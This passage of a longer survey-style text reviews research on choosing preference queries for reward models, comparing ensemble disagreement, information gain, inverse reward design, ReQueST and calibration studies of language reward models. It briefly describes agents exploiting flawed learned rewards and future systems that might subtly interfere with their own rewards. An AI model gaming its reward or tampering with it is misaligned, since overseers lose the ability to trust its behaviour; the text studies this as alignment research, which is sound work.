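Suppose a learner has an ensemble of reward models and can ask a person to compare two short clips of behaviour, A and B. One common rule is to pick the pair on which the models disagree most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) treats each model's prediction as a vote. If a fraction p of the models votes for A, the disagreement is the variance of the votes, p(1 − p). With ten models, a 5–5 split gives the maximum of 0.25, a 9–1 split gives 0.09, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

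The other common rule is to pick the pair with the largest expected information gain, meaning the pair whose answer should do most to show which models are right. For an ensemble, this equals the estimate of its epistemic uncertainty, the total entropy minus the members' average entropy. The two rules can rank questions differently, as an ensemble of three models shows:

| Models' probabilities that the person prefers A | Disagreement | Information gain |
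|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 0.22 | 0.48 bits |
| 51%, 51%, 49% | 0.22 | 0.0003 bits |

Both pairs split the models two to one, so they score the same on disagreement. For the first pair, the models make confident, opposite predictions, so the person's answer will be strong evidence against one side. For the second, every model predicts that the person will choose almost at random, so the answer will reveal very little.

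Neither rule accounts for whether a question matters. If the models' predictions differ as much about wind patterns as about brains, both questions score the same. A better rule would choose the question whose answer would most improve the agent's later behaviour. This improvement is called the question's value of information. Computing it is infeasible for large problems because it requires working out what the agent would do after each possible answer, in every situation it might meet. Disagreement and information gain are substitutes that require less computation.

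### Learning from clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained an agent and its reward model at the same time. Their system showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called the pair a tie, or answered "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. The researchers fitted the reward model to the remaining answers and trained the agent to earn the reward that the model predicted.

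The reward model was an ensemble of three predictors, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The system put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To choose questions, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most.

With 700 labels, agents on eight simulated robot tasks nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as computer-generated labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. In the driving game Enduro the agent beat one trained on the true reward, because people rewarded progress towards passing a car as well as passing it. One of the researchers also taught a simulated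 robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons and no hand-written reward function.

Christiano and colleagues then tested how much the choice of questions mattered by replacing the chosen pairs with random ones. They used computer-generated labels and averaged five runs for each robot task and three for each game. Choosing by disagreement did not help consistently, and on some tasks it made performance worse. They called the rule "a crude approximation" and would have preferred to use the value of information. The ensemble also had only three predictors. If they only vote, every pair scores either 0 or 2/9, so the system cannot rank the disputed pairs against each other.

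A separate test used only labels gathered at the start of training. As the agent learned, its behaviour took it into situations that the early clips did not cover. After this distribution shift, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played very long rallies. Asking for labels throughout training lets a person judge the agent's new behaviour, even if the system picks the clips at random.

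Shin and colleagues compared the rules on fixed recordings of earlier behaviour, so the agent never had to act in order to produce a question. They scored each result from 0, for random behaviour, to 100, for training on the true reward:

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
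| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Scores can exceed 100 because a learned reward can guide an agent better than the true one. Choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks, but each figure averages only three runs. Shin and colleagues also estimated uncertainty with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, and measured how much the output varied. Questions chosen this way often did worse than random ones.

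### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward function that a designer has written, whereas people in the clip experiments never write down a goal. It treats that function as evidence about the one she intended. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think about lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally will give lava an arbitrary value and may drive through it.

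Their method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she has in mind. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w* the weights she intended. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, such as the amount of dirt and grass crossed. Then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the intended weights. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever weight lava has in w*. Alice's reward therefore provides no evidence about that weight. If the robot initially thought it could be anything from −10 to +10, it still does.

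The robot then draws a sample of weights from the distribution and takes the route with the highest worst-case reward. It counts each lava square as roughly −10 and drives around it. If it maximised the average reward instead, it would treat lava as harmless, because the average lava weight is zero. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights, with worst-case planning as one way to do this.

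Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the problem:

- The robot has a ready-made feature that marks lava, but Alice's reward doesn't penalise it.
- The robot has two sensors that agree about all the terrain in training. On the test map, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
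- The robot has no lava feature. Each square produces 50 noisy numbers, and the reward is a linear function of them.
- The robot also starts from the 50 numbers, but a classifier first labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on its output.

The version with two sensors closely resembles the tank story, because two features coincide in training but differ later. A literal robot may head for the lava if Alice's reward happens to rely on the sensor that mistakes lava for the target. The cautious robot takes into account that a reward based on the other sensor would have fitted equally well in training, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify as one.

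The cautious robot also entered less lava than the literal one when it had no lava feature. The version with a classifier was much harder for both robots. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target before the robot evaluated the square.

This method comes close to what MIRI asked for, because it detects that the reward leaves the value of lava undetermined, even though no one has mentioned lava. But the robot then avoids the unfamiliar terrain instead of asking about it. It would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason, which is a general drawback of worst-case planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key next step. They also warned that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. For example, if the robot received only the colour of each square as red, green and blue values, probably no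 linear reward over those values would express what Alice wanted.

### Questions for the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added active querying to inverse reward design. In its example, Alice writes a reward for an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She penalises price and then layovers, and stops when the assistant picks the right flight from the training list, a $7 nonstop. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Given a different list, the assistant buys a cheap overnight ticket.

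Her finished reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best in the training list, not how she would rank the others. That ranking would show her view of overnight flights, so the active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, neither of which leads to the best flight. With one, the assistant would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

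The system chooses each question by its expected information gain. Some questions offer a short list of complete reward functions. Others fix most of the weights and let Alice adjust one or a few while she watches how the behaviour changes.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight lists with 20 features and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The learner usually considered a million candidate rewards. It asked 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured its performance in 100 new ones. In a smaller test with 10,000 candidates, even short lists of rewards chosen at random did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing the lists by information gain improved the results substantially, especially in later rounds, when little uncertainty remained and a random question was unlikely to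 address it. Building each list one reward at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists.

But this method's questions compare behaviour only in the training environment. If no route there crosses lava, Alice's answers cannot reveal how much weight she gives it. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest designing new training environments as a possible remedy.

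### Questions about behaviour that never happened

A system called ReQueST creates its own situations to ask about. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a train that can stay on its track or switch to another. One reward hypothesis is that the train should harm as few people as possible, and the other is that it should never switch onto a track with someone on it. The hypotheses agree on all the training data, which contains only cases where one track has nobody on it or where staying on course would harm fewer people than switching. They disagree only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more, so ReQueST would construct such a case and ask about it.

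The system first learns from recorded behaviour which starting situations are likely and what each action leads to. It then searches for an imaginary sequence of events τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the question would be, p(τ) is how probable the sequence is, and λ sets the importance of realism. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The system retrains its ensemble of reward models on the labels and searches again, using four versions of J:

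- Ensemble disagreement finds behaviour that the models rate differently.
- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the models may be rating too highly.
- Low predicted reward finds examples of what the models consider unsafe, so that the user can check them.
- Novelty finds behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled, which helps early on, when the uncertainty estimates are poor.

Searching for high predicted reward can expose errors that don't show up as disagreement between the models. If all the models overrate animatronics, the search would still find them, and the user would see them before any agent built them.

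Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square, near its goal, and later started from the opposite corner, near a trap. The comparison methods could query the user only about places the agent reached during training, and it rarely went near the trap. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Across this task, a car-racing game and a handwritten-digit test, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the other methods.

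In another experiment, the comparison method also used imaginary situations but picked them at random. ReQueST still did clearly better at car racing. In the other two tasks, its main advantage was needing fewer questions, so most of the gain in those tasks came from being able to ask about places or digits outside the training environment at all.

ReQueST can only query users about situations its generator can produce, and a generator trained only on happy human beings might never produce an animatronic. In the digit test, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4, but the generator had learned from images of all ten. In the navigation task, the researchers had to set λ to zero so that the system could place the agent anywhere, including in the trap. In car racing, however, strictly realistic questions worked best, probably because users find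 unrealistic images hard to judge.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to supply data for the generator. They then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each one, rating how good each moment was. The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST reduced falls by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors' mistakes caused all the falls during its training.

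This is good evidence that people can usefully answer questions about imaginary behaviour. It doesn't show that uncertainty is a good guide for choosing questions, because Rahtz and colleagues left out the search for disagreement. They began with clips of random behaviour and then used only clips with very high or very low predicted reward. They also assumed that people can recognise an unsafe state, and noted that this may not hold for future systems that subtly interfere with their own rewards.

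### Subspace inference

A larger ensemble gives a finer measure of uncertainty, but every member needs its own training. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe a cheaper way to obtain many reward models. Earlier research had found that a network can often learn a task by adjusting far fewer numbers than it has weights. They therefore write the full set of weights as

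θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is a starting network, A is a fixed matrix and z is a list of only 200 numbers. The method keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over z. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. It can then draw any number of values of z and turn each into a complete reward model.

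Zhou and Biyik tested this method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 8 initial labels and 60 questions per task. A program answered the questions by comparing the clips' true rewards, and was wrong roughly 5–15% of the time. With 100 sampled models, the method predicted new comparisons at least as well as four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five.

Selecting questions by information gain made very little difference to the new method. On the paper's measure of how quickly predictions improved, selected questions beat random ones by 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). For the ensemble, the advantage was 0.12, which was significant. But when both used selected questions, the new method beat the ensemble by 0.05. Even with random questions, the new method would therefore have beaten the ensemble with selected questions by about 0.04, so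 a better way of learning from the answers contributed more than a better choice of questions.

Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration. Of the five methods, the new one had the lowest expected calibration error and the second-best Brier score, behind the ensemble with selected questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so it penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. These results are encouraging but limited evidence, because they come from three runs on a single task and the test comparisons were of the same kind as those used in training. They don't show whether the probabilities would stay calibrated in unfamiliar situations.

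The results were weaker when a crowd of real people made the comparisons. None of the methods predicted their choices well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters had different preferences, which a distribution with a single peak cannot represent. They designed the method for one annotator and say it is unclear whether it would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

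### When the experimenter knows the true reward

Experimenters often give the learner much of what MIRI wanted it to discover. Mindermann and colleagues drew the true reward from the learner's list of candidates. They also generated the simulated human's answers with the same formula and error rate that the learner used to interpret them. This guaranteed realizability and a correct model of the human. Success under these conditions shows that a method can work once someone has supplied suitable features and a correct model of how people answer. The researchers also decided what counted as good in the tests with real people. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to draw high values near apples and negative ones near the edge. They also added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have taught the agent to stand beside one.

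Failures in these worlds are more informative than successes because the conditions are so favourable. When Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement could do worse than choosing them at random, the labels came from a program that always applied the true reward, so noisy or inconsistent raters could not have been the cause.

Some simulated worlds are poor tests of a reward model because an agent can score well in them without an accurate reward. Shin and colleagues took a popular set of benchmarks, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour, and replaced every reward with the same constant. On one task with a hopping robot, the agent scored 1,127 with the constant and 1,046 with the true reward. If the recordings mostly show competent behaviour, an agent can do well by copying them. Shin and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing questions on tasks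 where a constant reward did badly.

Zhou and Biyik used tasks from the same collection and checked for this problem by training agents with all rewards set to zero. On most tasks these agents did worse than the others. Even so, agents trained on the reward models from all five methods performed about equally well, although the models clearly differed in how accurately they predicted comparisons.

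Because the experimenter knows the true reward in these worlds, they can also tell when a learner is confident but wrong. Mindermann and colleagues ran a test in which the true reward depended on combinations of features, with hundreds of terms, while the questions still involved only simple weighted sums. A learner that considered rewards with such combinations did well. Another learner considered only weighted sums, so the true reward was not among its hypotheses. Its uncertainty fell to a low level as it received answers, but it still performed badly in new environments. Someone monitoring only its uncertainty would have concluded that it had almost no questions left to ask.

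## Measurements of whether language reward models know where they are wrong

A language reward model can also be confident and wrong, and the usual test of calibration may not reveal it. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs of answers and each time gives its choice a 70% chance of being right. It is right on all 50 pairs of a familiar kind and on 20 of 50 pairs of an unfamiliar kind. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy of 70%, so it is calibrated. But it does worse than a coin toss on the unfamiliar pairs while being just as confident about them as about the familiar ones.

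The expected calibration error (ECE) of this model is zero. This weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, usually over ten confidence groups, is

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where group m contains nₘ of the n comparisons, accₘ is the share of them that the model got right, and confₘ is its average confidence in them. All 100 comparisons in the example fall into one group, with an accuracy and a confidence of 70%. Grouping them by familiarity would expose a gap of 30 percentage points in each half, with too little confidence in one and too much in the other. But that takes someone who already knows which pairs are unfamiliar.

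A model that estimates its epistemic uncertainty can output a range as well as a single probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such models from ETH Zurich, defines calibration for the ranges too. Each answer gets a reward r and an uncertainty u, so its true reward plausibly lies between r − βu and r + βu, where the number β sets the width. The highest plausible probability that people prefer A to B combines the top of A's range with the bottom of B's:

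p_high = σ([r(A) + βu(A)] − [r(B) − βu(B)]).

The lowest plausible probability that A is preferred to B comes from lowering r(A) and raising r(B), each by β times its uncertainty. The highest comes from the opposite adjustments. If r(A) is 1, r(B) is 0, both uncertainties are 0.5 and β is 2, the model predicts 73%, with bounds of 27% and 95%.

The calibration error of the bounds counts only violations. For upper bounds it is

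Σ (nₘ/n) × max(freqₘ − p_highₘ, 0),

where each group now contains pairs with similar upper bounds, p_highₘ is their average bound, and freqₘ is how often people preferred A. A vague model does well on this measure, since bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would score a perfect zero. Averaging can also hide the same failure as before. If the model in the example gave bounds of 60% and 80% on every pair, its bound error would be zero, although its true rate of success on the unfamiliar half is 40%.

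### Ensembles with a common ancestor

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work. Gleave and Irving tried to reduce this work by using an ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label.

Their data were human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same pretrained 417-million-parameter language model, with its own random final layer. They trained all of each copy's layers on the human choices, leaving out a random half of the comparisons and counting the rest double. At each step they drew 16 random comparisons and used the ensemble to pick one for labelling, until they had 4,096 labels.

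None of the three rules tested for picking pairs produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The first rule took the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, the second took the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and the third drew a member at random and took the pair to which it gave the highest reward.

Poor calibration could not explain this, because the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the 50% rule failed because raters disagreed much more about some pairs than others, which led the rule to select pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement rule should have avoided this problem.

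To find out why it didn't, they trained a stand-in for the human raters on the full data set and used it to label comparisons for new ensembles. This gave them the exact probability of each answer, which a real rater's single answer does not reveal. They measured how far each prediction was from that probability and checked whether the ensemble members disagreed more where the error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if both put the comparisons in the same order and 0 if they were unrelated, was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

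Gleave and Irving blame the ensemble members' shared starting point, the pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps most of what that model has learned, but this also keeps the members similar, so they tend to make the same mistakes, as the ten tank classifiers did when they all learned brightness. If this is right, developers may have to choose between saving labels through pretraining and saving them through active querying. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, but they did not test this, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

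Their negative result also has limits. Judging summaries is a narrow task, in which random comparisons may already be about as informative as any others. The ensemble could only choose among existing pairs, not construct better ones. The correlation was still rising as the ensemble grew, and they thought thousands of members might be enough.

### Answers unlike the training data

Two later experiments measured how confidence and disagreement change as answers become less familiar. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model whose training data included English summaries on material translated into French, Spanish and German. On the original English pairs, the model was right 72.3% of the time, with a calibration error of 14.5%. Translating only the summaries lowered accuracy to 65.7% and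 raised the calibration error to 20%. Translating only the texts being summarized lowered accuracy by two points and slightly improved calibration.

They then inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries at random. After a few changes, the model's accuracy had fallen faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. After many changes, its confidence had fallen too, and it was better calibrated than on the original summaries. This recovery is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether people would still prefer the same summary once most of its words are random. The overconfidence is more worrying because an animatronic resembles a happy person in nearly every respect, which makes it closer to the slightly altered summaries than to the scrambled ones.

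LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with a score computed from the two rewards, −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is high when both rewards are low. Given an English pair and a pair with translated summaries, the score would identify the translated one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak detection, and the score depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons leave undetermined. The study covers only one small, old reward model.

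Disagreement between reward models may be a better sign of error further from the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and a third to judge true quality. On ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On strange answers constructed by a search to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70, so wide disagreement was a good sign of a bad answer. But a search for disagreement cannot find answers that both models overrate.

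### Four ways to put a range on a reward

Most studies of reward uncertainty adopt one method and report whether some application improved. RewardUQ instead compares four methods on the quality of the uncertainty itself:

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 small networks read the same fixed language model's internal representation of the answer. Their rewards differ. |
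| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments, each spread through all the layers of the language model, produce different rewards. |
| Dropout | The program switches off random parts of the final representation 20 times and records how much the reward varies. |
| Bayesian linear head | One weighted sum of the features in the representation gives the reward. The uncertainty is large where the training comparisons hardly constrain the weights. |

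For the first three, u is the standard deviation of the rewards. The dropout method has no separate reward model, so it calculates the reward from how much more likely an answer is under the trained assistant than under the original one.

The Bayesian head comes closest to MIRI's request for a way to find the dimensions along which the data gives little information. If z is the list of numbers that represents an answer, then

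u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose z has two features. In 100 training comparisons, the two answers differ by 1 in the first feature and never differ in the second. With λ = 0.01, an answer with only the first feature gets an uncertainty of about 0.1, and one with only the second gets 10. If the second feature were "has no brain", the model would be a hundred times less certain about animatronics, even though no training comparison involved one. The method works only if the representation already separates this feature, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding the right variables.

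RewardUQ tests the methods on general-purpose Qwen 3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already tuned on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter and dropout methods need more computation, so the paper tests them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The three training sets contain about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The test set is RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

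The main analysis looks closely at two models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For both, every method had a calibration error below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. Across all settings, the errors were typically below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.04 for bounds. One exception was the ensemble of small heads on the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, where the bound error rose sharply.

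These figures are good, but they are easier to achieve than they look. The researchers first discarded settings with high calibration errors on a separate validation set and chose the width of the ranges by hand, with β at 2 for some methods and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The smaller models also gave many probabilities near 50%, which helps keep calibration error low.

RewardUQ therefore also checks whether a model is confident more often when it is right than when it is wrong. It counts a prediction as confident if the reward ranges of the two answers do not overlap. The simplest version of its score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. The model in the opening example would score zero because it treats every pair alike. The version in the main results adds some credit for overall accuracy.

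The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble both use a fixed representation, and they did much better on the Skywork models, which had already been trained to represent what people prefer. On general-purpose models, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which adjust the language model itself. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, which may explain some of its disappointing results.

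Larger models brought diminishing returns. Accuracy mostly rose or levelled off, but confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident successes increased, which RewardUQ attributes to overconfidence in larger models. If this continues at larger sizes, more accurate reward models will not necessarily be better at signalling their errors. The study examines the uncertainty estimates on their own, so it does not test them in reinforcement learning, where the assistant changes its answers in response to the reward.

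### Claims that active selection saves labels

If a model's uncertainty is informative, it should help the model choose what to ask. Two years after the null result on summaries, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported that choosing queries this way greatly reduced the number needed. For each prompt, a small Gemini model wrote 100 candidate answers, and an ensemble of ten heads on that model selected two of them for comparison. After training, the system generated 100 answers to each new prompt and returned the one with the highest reward.

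The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws a member of the ensemble at random and takes the answer that this member ranks highest, then draws again until it gets a different answer. Suppose six of the ten members rank answer A highest, three rank B highest and one ranks C highest. The rule then pairs A with B about 70% of the time. It never selects an answer that no member ranks highest, however much the members' scores for that answer differ. With this rule, the system needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that random pairs achieved with 30,000.

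Picking the pair with the most disagreement, as Gleave and Irving had done, worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help find good answers. Soares's system that asks about wind for a week has the same fault. Double Thompson sampling avoids it by asking only about answers that might be chosen. It would therefore ask about animatronics only if at least one member ranked them highest.

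They also checked whether the ensemble's uncertainty was real. A fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side both have a 50% chance of heads on the next flip. But two flips of the fair coin match only half the time, while two flips of the other always match. Predicting several outcomes together can therefore separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which predicting single outcomes cannot do. The ensemble did about as well as one reward model with no uncertainty estimate on single comparisons, and much better on joint predictions. They call this a sanity check, and it was easy to pass because a single model cannot represent epistemic uncertainty.

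*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and an ensemble of 100 heads. The system retrains the assistant as labels arrive. For each prompt, it generates 16 answers and selects for labeling the pair on which the heads disagree most. When the prompt was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative, the heads disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most on "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing pairs at random would often waste labels on answers like the first two, which mean the same thing.

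With fewer than 20,000 labels, Asghari and colleagues' system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. The conventional system collected all its labels on answers from the original model, so the tenfold reduction comes from both continual retraining and better questions. They report large gains from each. Their figure of a thousandfold reduction at one million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

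### Large gaps or near-ties

The results of Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, suggest that the savings may have less to do with uncertainty than with picking answers of very different quality. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models, used different rules to pick two of them for labelling, and trained a new assistant and a new reward model on each resulting data set. The assistants learned directly from the comparisons by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on their benchmarks:

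| Rule for picking the two answers | Assistant | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Probable best with probable worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap on optimistic estimates | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best with worst, after a judge has scored all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model, unlabelled | +0.137 | +0.100 |

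The paper treats differences below 0.008 for assistants and 0.02 for reward models as insignificant. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain comparison produced no better a reward model than choosing at random, and a worse assistant. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, was worse than random on both. It tended to pair two strong answers, which helps find the best answer but gives another model little to learn from.

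The two rules that select pairs with large gaps did much better. Assistants trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed assistants trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full data set without active selection. Both rules use the ensemble's uncertainty, but scoring all 30 answers and pairing the best with the worst worked about as well without uncertainty estimates, though it required many more judgements. The main comparison doesn't include a rule that selects pairs only by the largest gap in predicted reward, so it does not show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

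*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the opposite advice and reports gains from asking about near-ties. The Bradley–Terry formula supports this in theory. The information one label gives about the gap between two rewards is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.045 when one answer's reward is higher by 3. But the calculation assumes that raters choose by the formula and that the model can represent what separates the two answers. Asking about pairs with a large gap also has a practical advantage, because their labels are seldom wrong. Neither piece of advice is about finding the questions that a data set has left open.

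In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. They trained assistants of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO while collecting new labels. They tested only one active method, which first picked the prompts on which the assistant's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection. They think that modern pretrained models need so little steering that almost any sample of their own answers is informative enough. Active selection did help a small Gemma model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when it trained on random pairs but kept it when it trained on selected ones.

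The clearest example of uncertainty reducing the need for labels comes from mathematics. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models, which judge each step of a solution as well as its result. They used an ensemble of heads to evaluate each solution up to the first step it predicted was wrong. They requested labels if, for any of those steps, the average prediction was less than 95% confident or the heads' predictions varied by more than a small threshold. With half the labels, the model found errors as well as one trained on all 100,000 solutions, and it scored 3.3% higher than a model trained on a random half.

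Using both signals worked better than using either alone, so low average confidence was useful here, although it had not helped with summaries. This is probably because a step in a proof is either correct or not, which leaves raters little to disagree about. A prediction near 50% then usually means that the model lacks knowledge that a label would supply. Human values are probably more like the summaries, since people often disagree about which outcome is better.

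The favourable results and the null result of 2022 also differ in where their labels came from. Gleave and Irving tested their selection rules on real human choices. The two Google DeepMind studies used another reward model as the rater, Melikidze and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and Duan and colleagues used a reasoning model to check the mathematics. The simulated rater of 2024 gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, but its answers varied exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The reward model that learned from it used the same formula, so it had a correct model of how its rater answers, as in many of the simulated worlds.

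The ensembles in the favourable studies also had more pairs of answers to choose from. With 100 new answers to a prompt, an ensemble can choose from 4,950 pairs, whereas Gleave and Irving's ensemble had 16 existing pairs to choose from at each step. A larger choice makes a good selection rule more valuable, but it cannot fully explain the favourable results, because two of the three rules recommended in the bandit literature did worse than random selection when there were 30 answers per prompt.

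### Which calibration, and on which data

Reward models can now indicate their likely errors better than the one in the opening example, at least on the comparisons that developers commonly use. *CAMEL* (2026) examined six language models from different families and found that their mistakes clustered where the margin between the two options was small. Accuracy rose steadily with confidence on both general and code comparisons. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) builds a system in which a reward model handles most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to a more capable and more expensive judge. This resembles MIRI's proposal, with a machine in place of the human.

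Average calibration is also easy to repair with labelled examples similar to the data on which the model will operate. *WildReward* (2026) converts the difference d between two scores into a confidence of σ(a·d + b), fits a and b on half of a benchmark, and reports a calibration error below 3% on the other half. This correction gives any two pairs with the same d the same confidence, so it could not separate the familiar pairs from the unfamiliar ones in the opening example.

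*Judging with Confidence* (2025) found large calibration errors in language-model judges that state their confidence in words, even when the prompt asked the model to reason first. Training the judges to match the proportion of people who prefer each answer reduced the errors substantially. A judge calibrated to that target would report an even split when people are evenly divided. This describes aleatoric uncertainty well, but it doesn't show whether the judge can distinguish a question that divides people from one it lacks the knowledge to judge.

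On benchmark comparisons of chat, safety, reasoning and code, reward models' probabilities can therefore match observed frequencies to within a few percentage points, or at worst about ten, and the models have low confidence in many of the comparisons they get wrong. The direct evidence that they can measure epistemic uncertainty is scarcer and weaker. It consists mainly of the correlation of 0.36 on summaries, better joint predictions than a model that had little chance of making good ones, and disagreement that became informative only on answers designed to cause it. RewardUQ's bounds are meant to express epistemic uncertainty, but its tests check them against average frequencies.

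None of these data sets has a deliberate gap like the missing animatronics. A model could be perfectly calibrated on all of them and still give the same confident answer about a smiling animatronic as about a happy person.

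## Experiments that optimize against uncertain reward models

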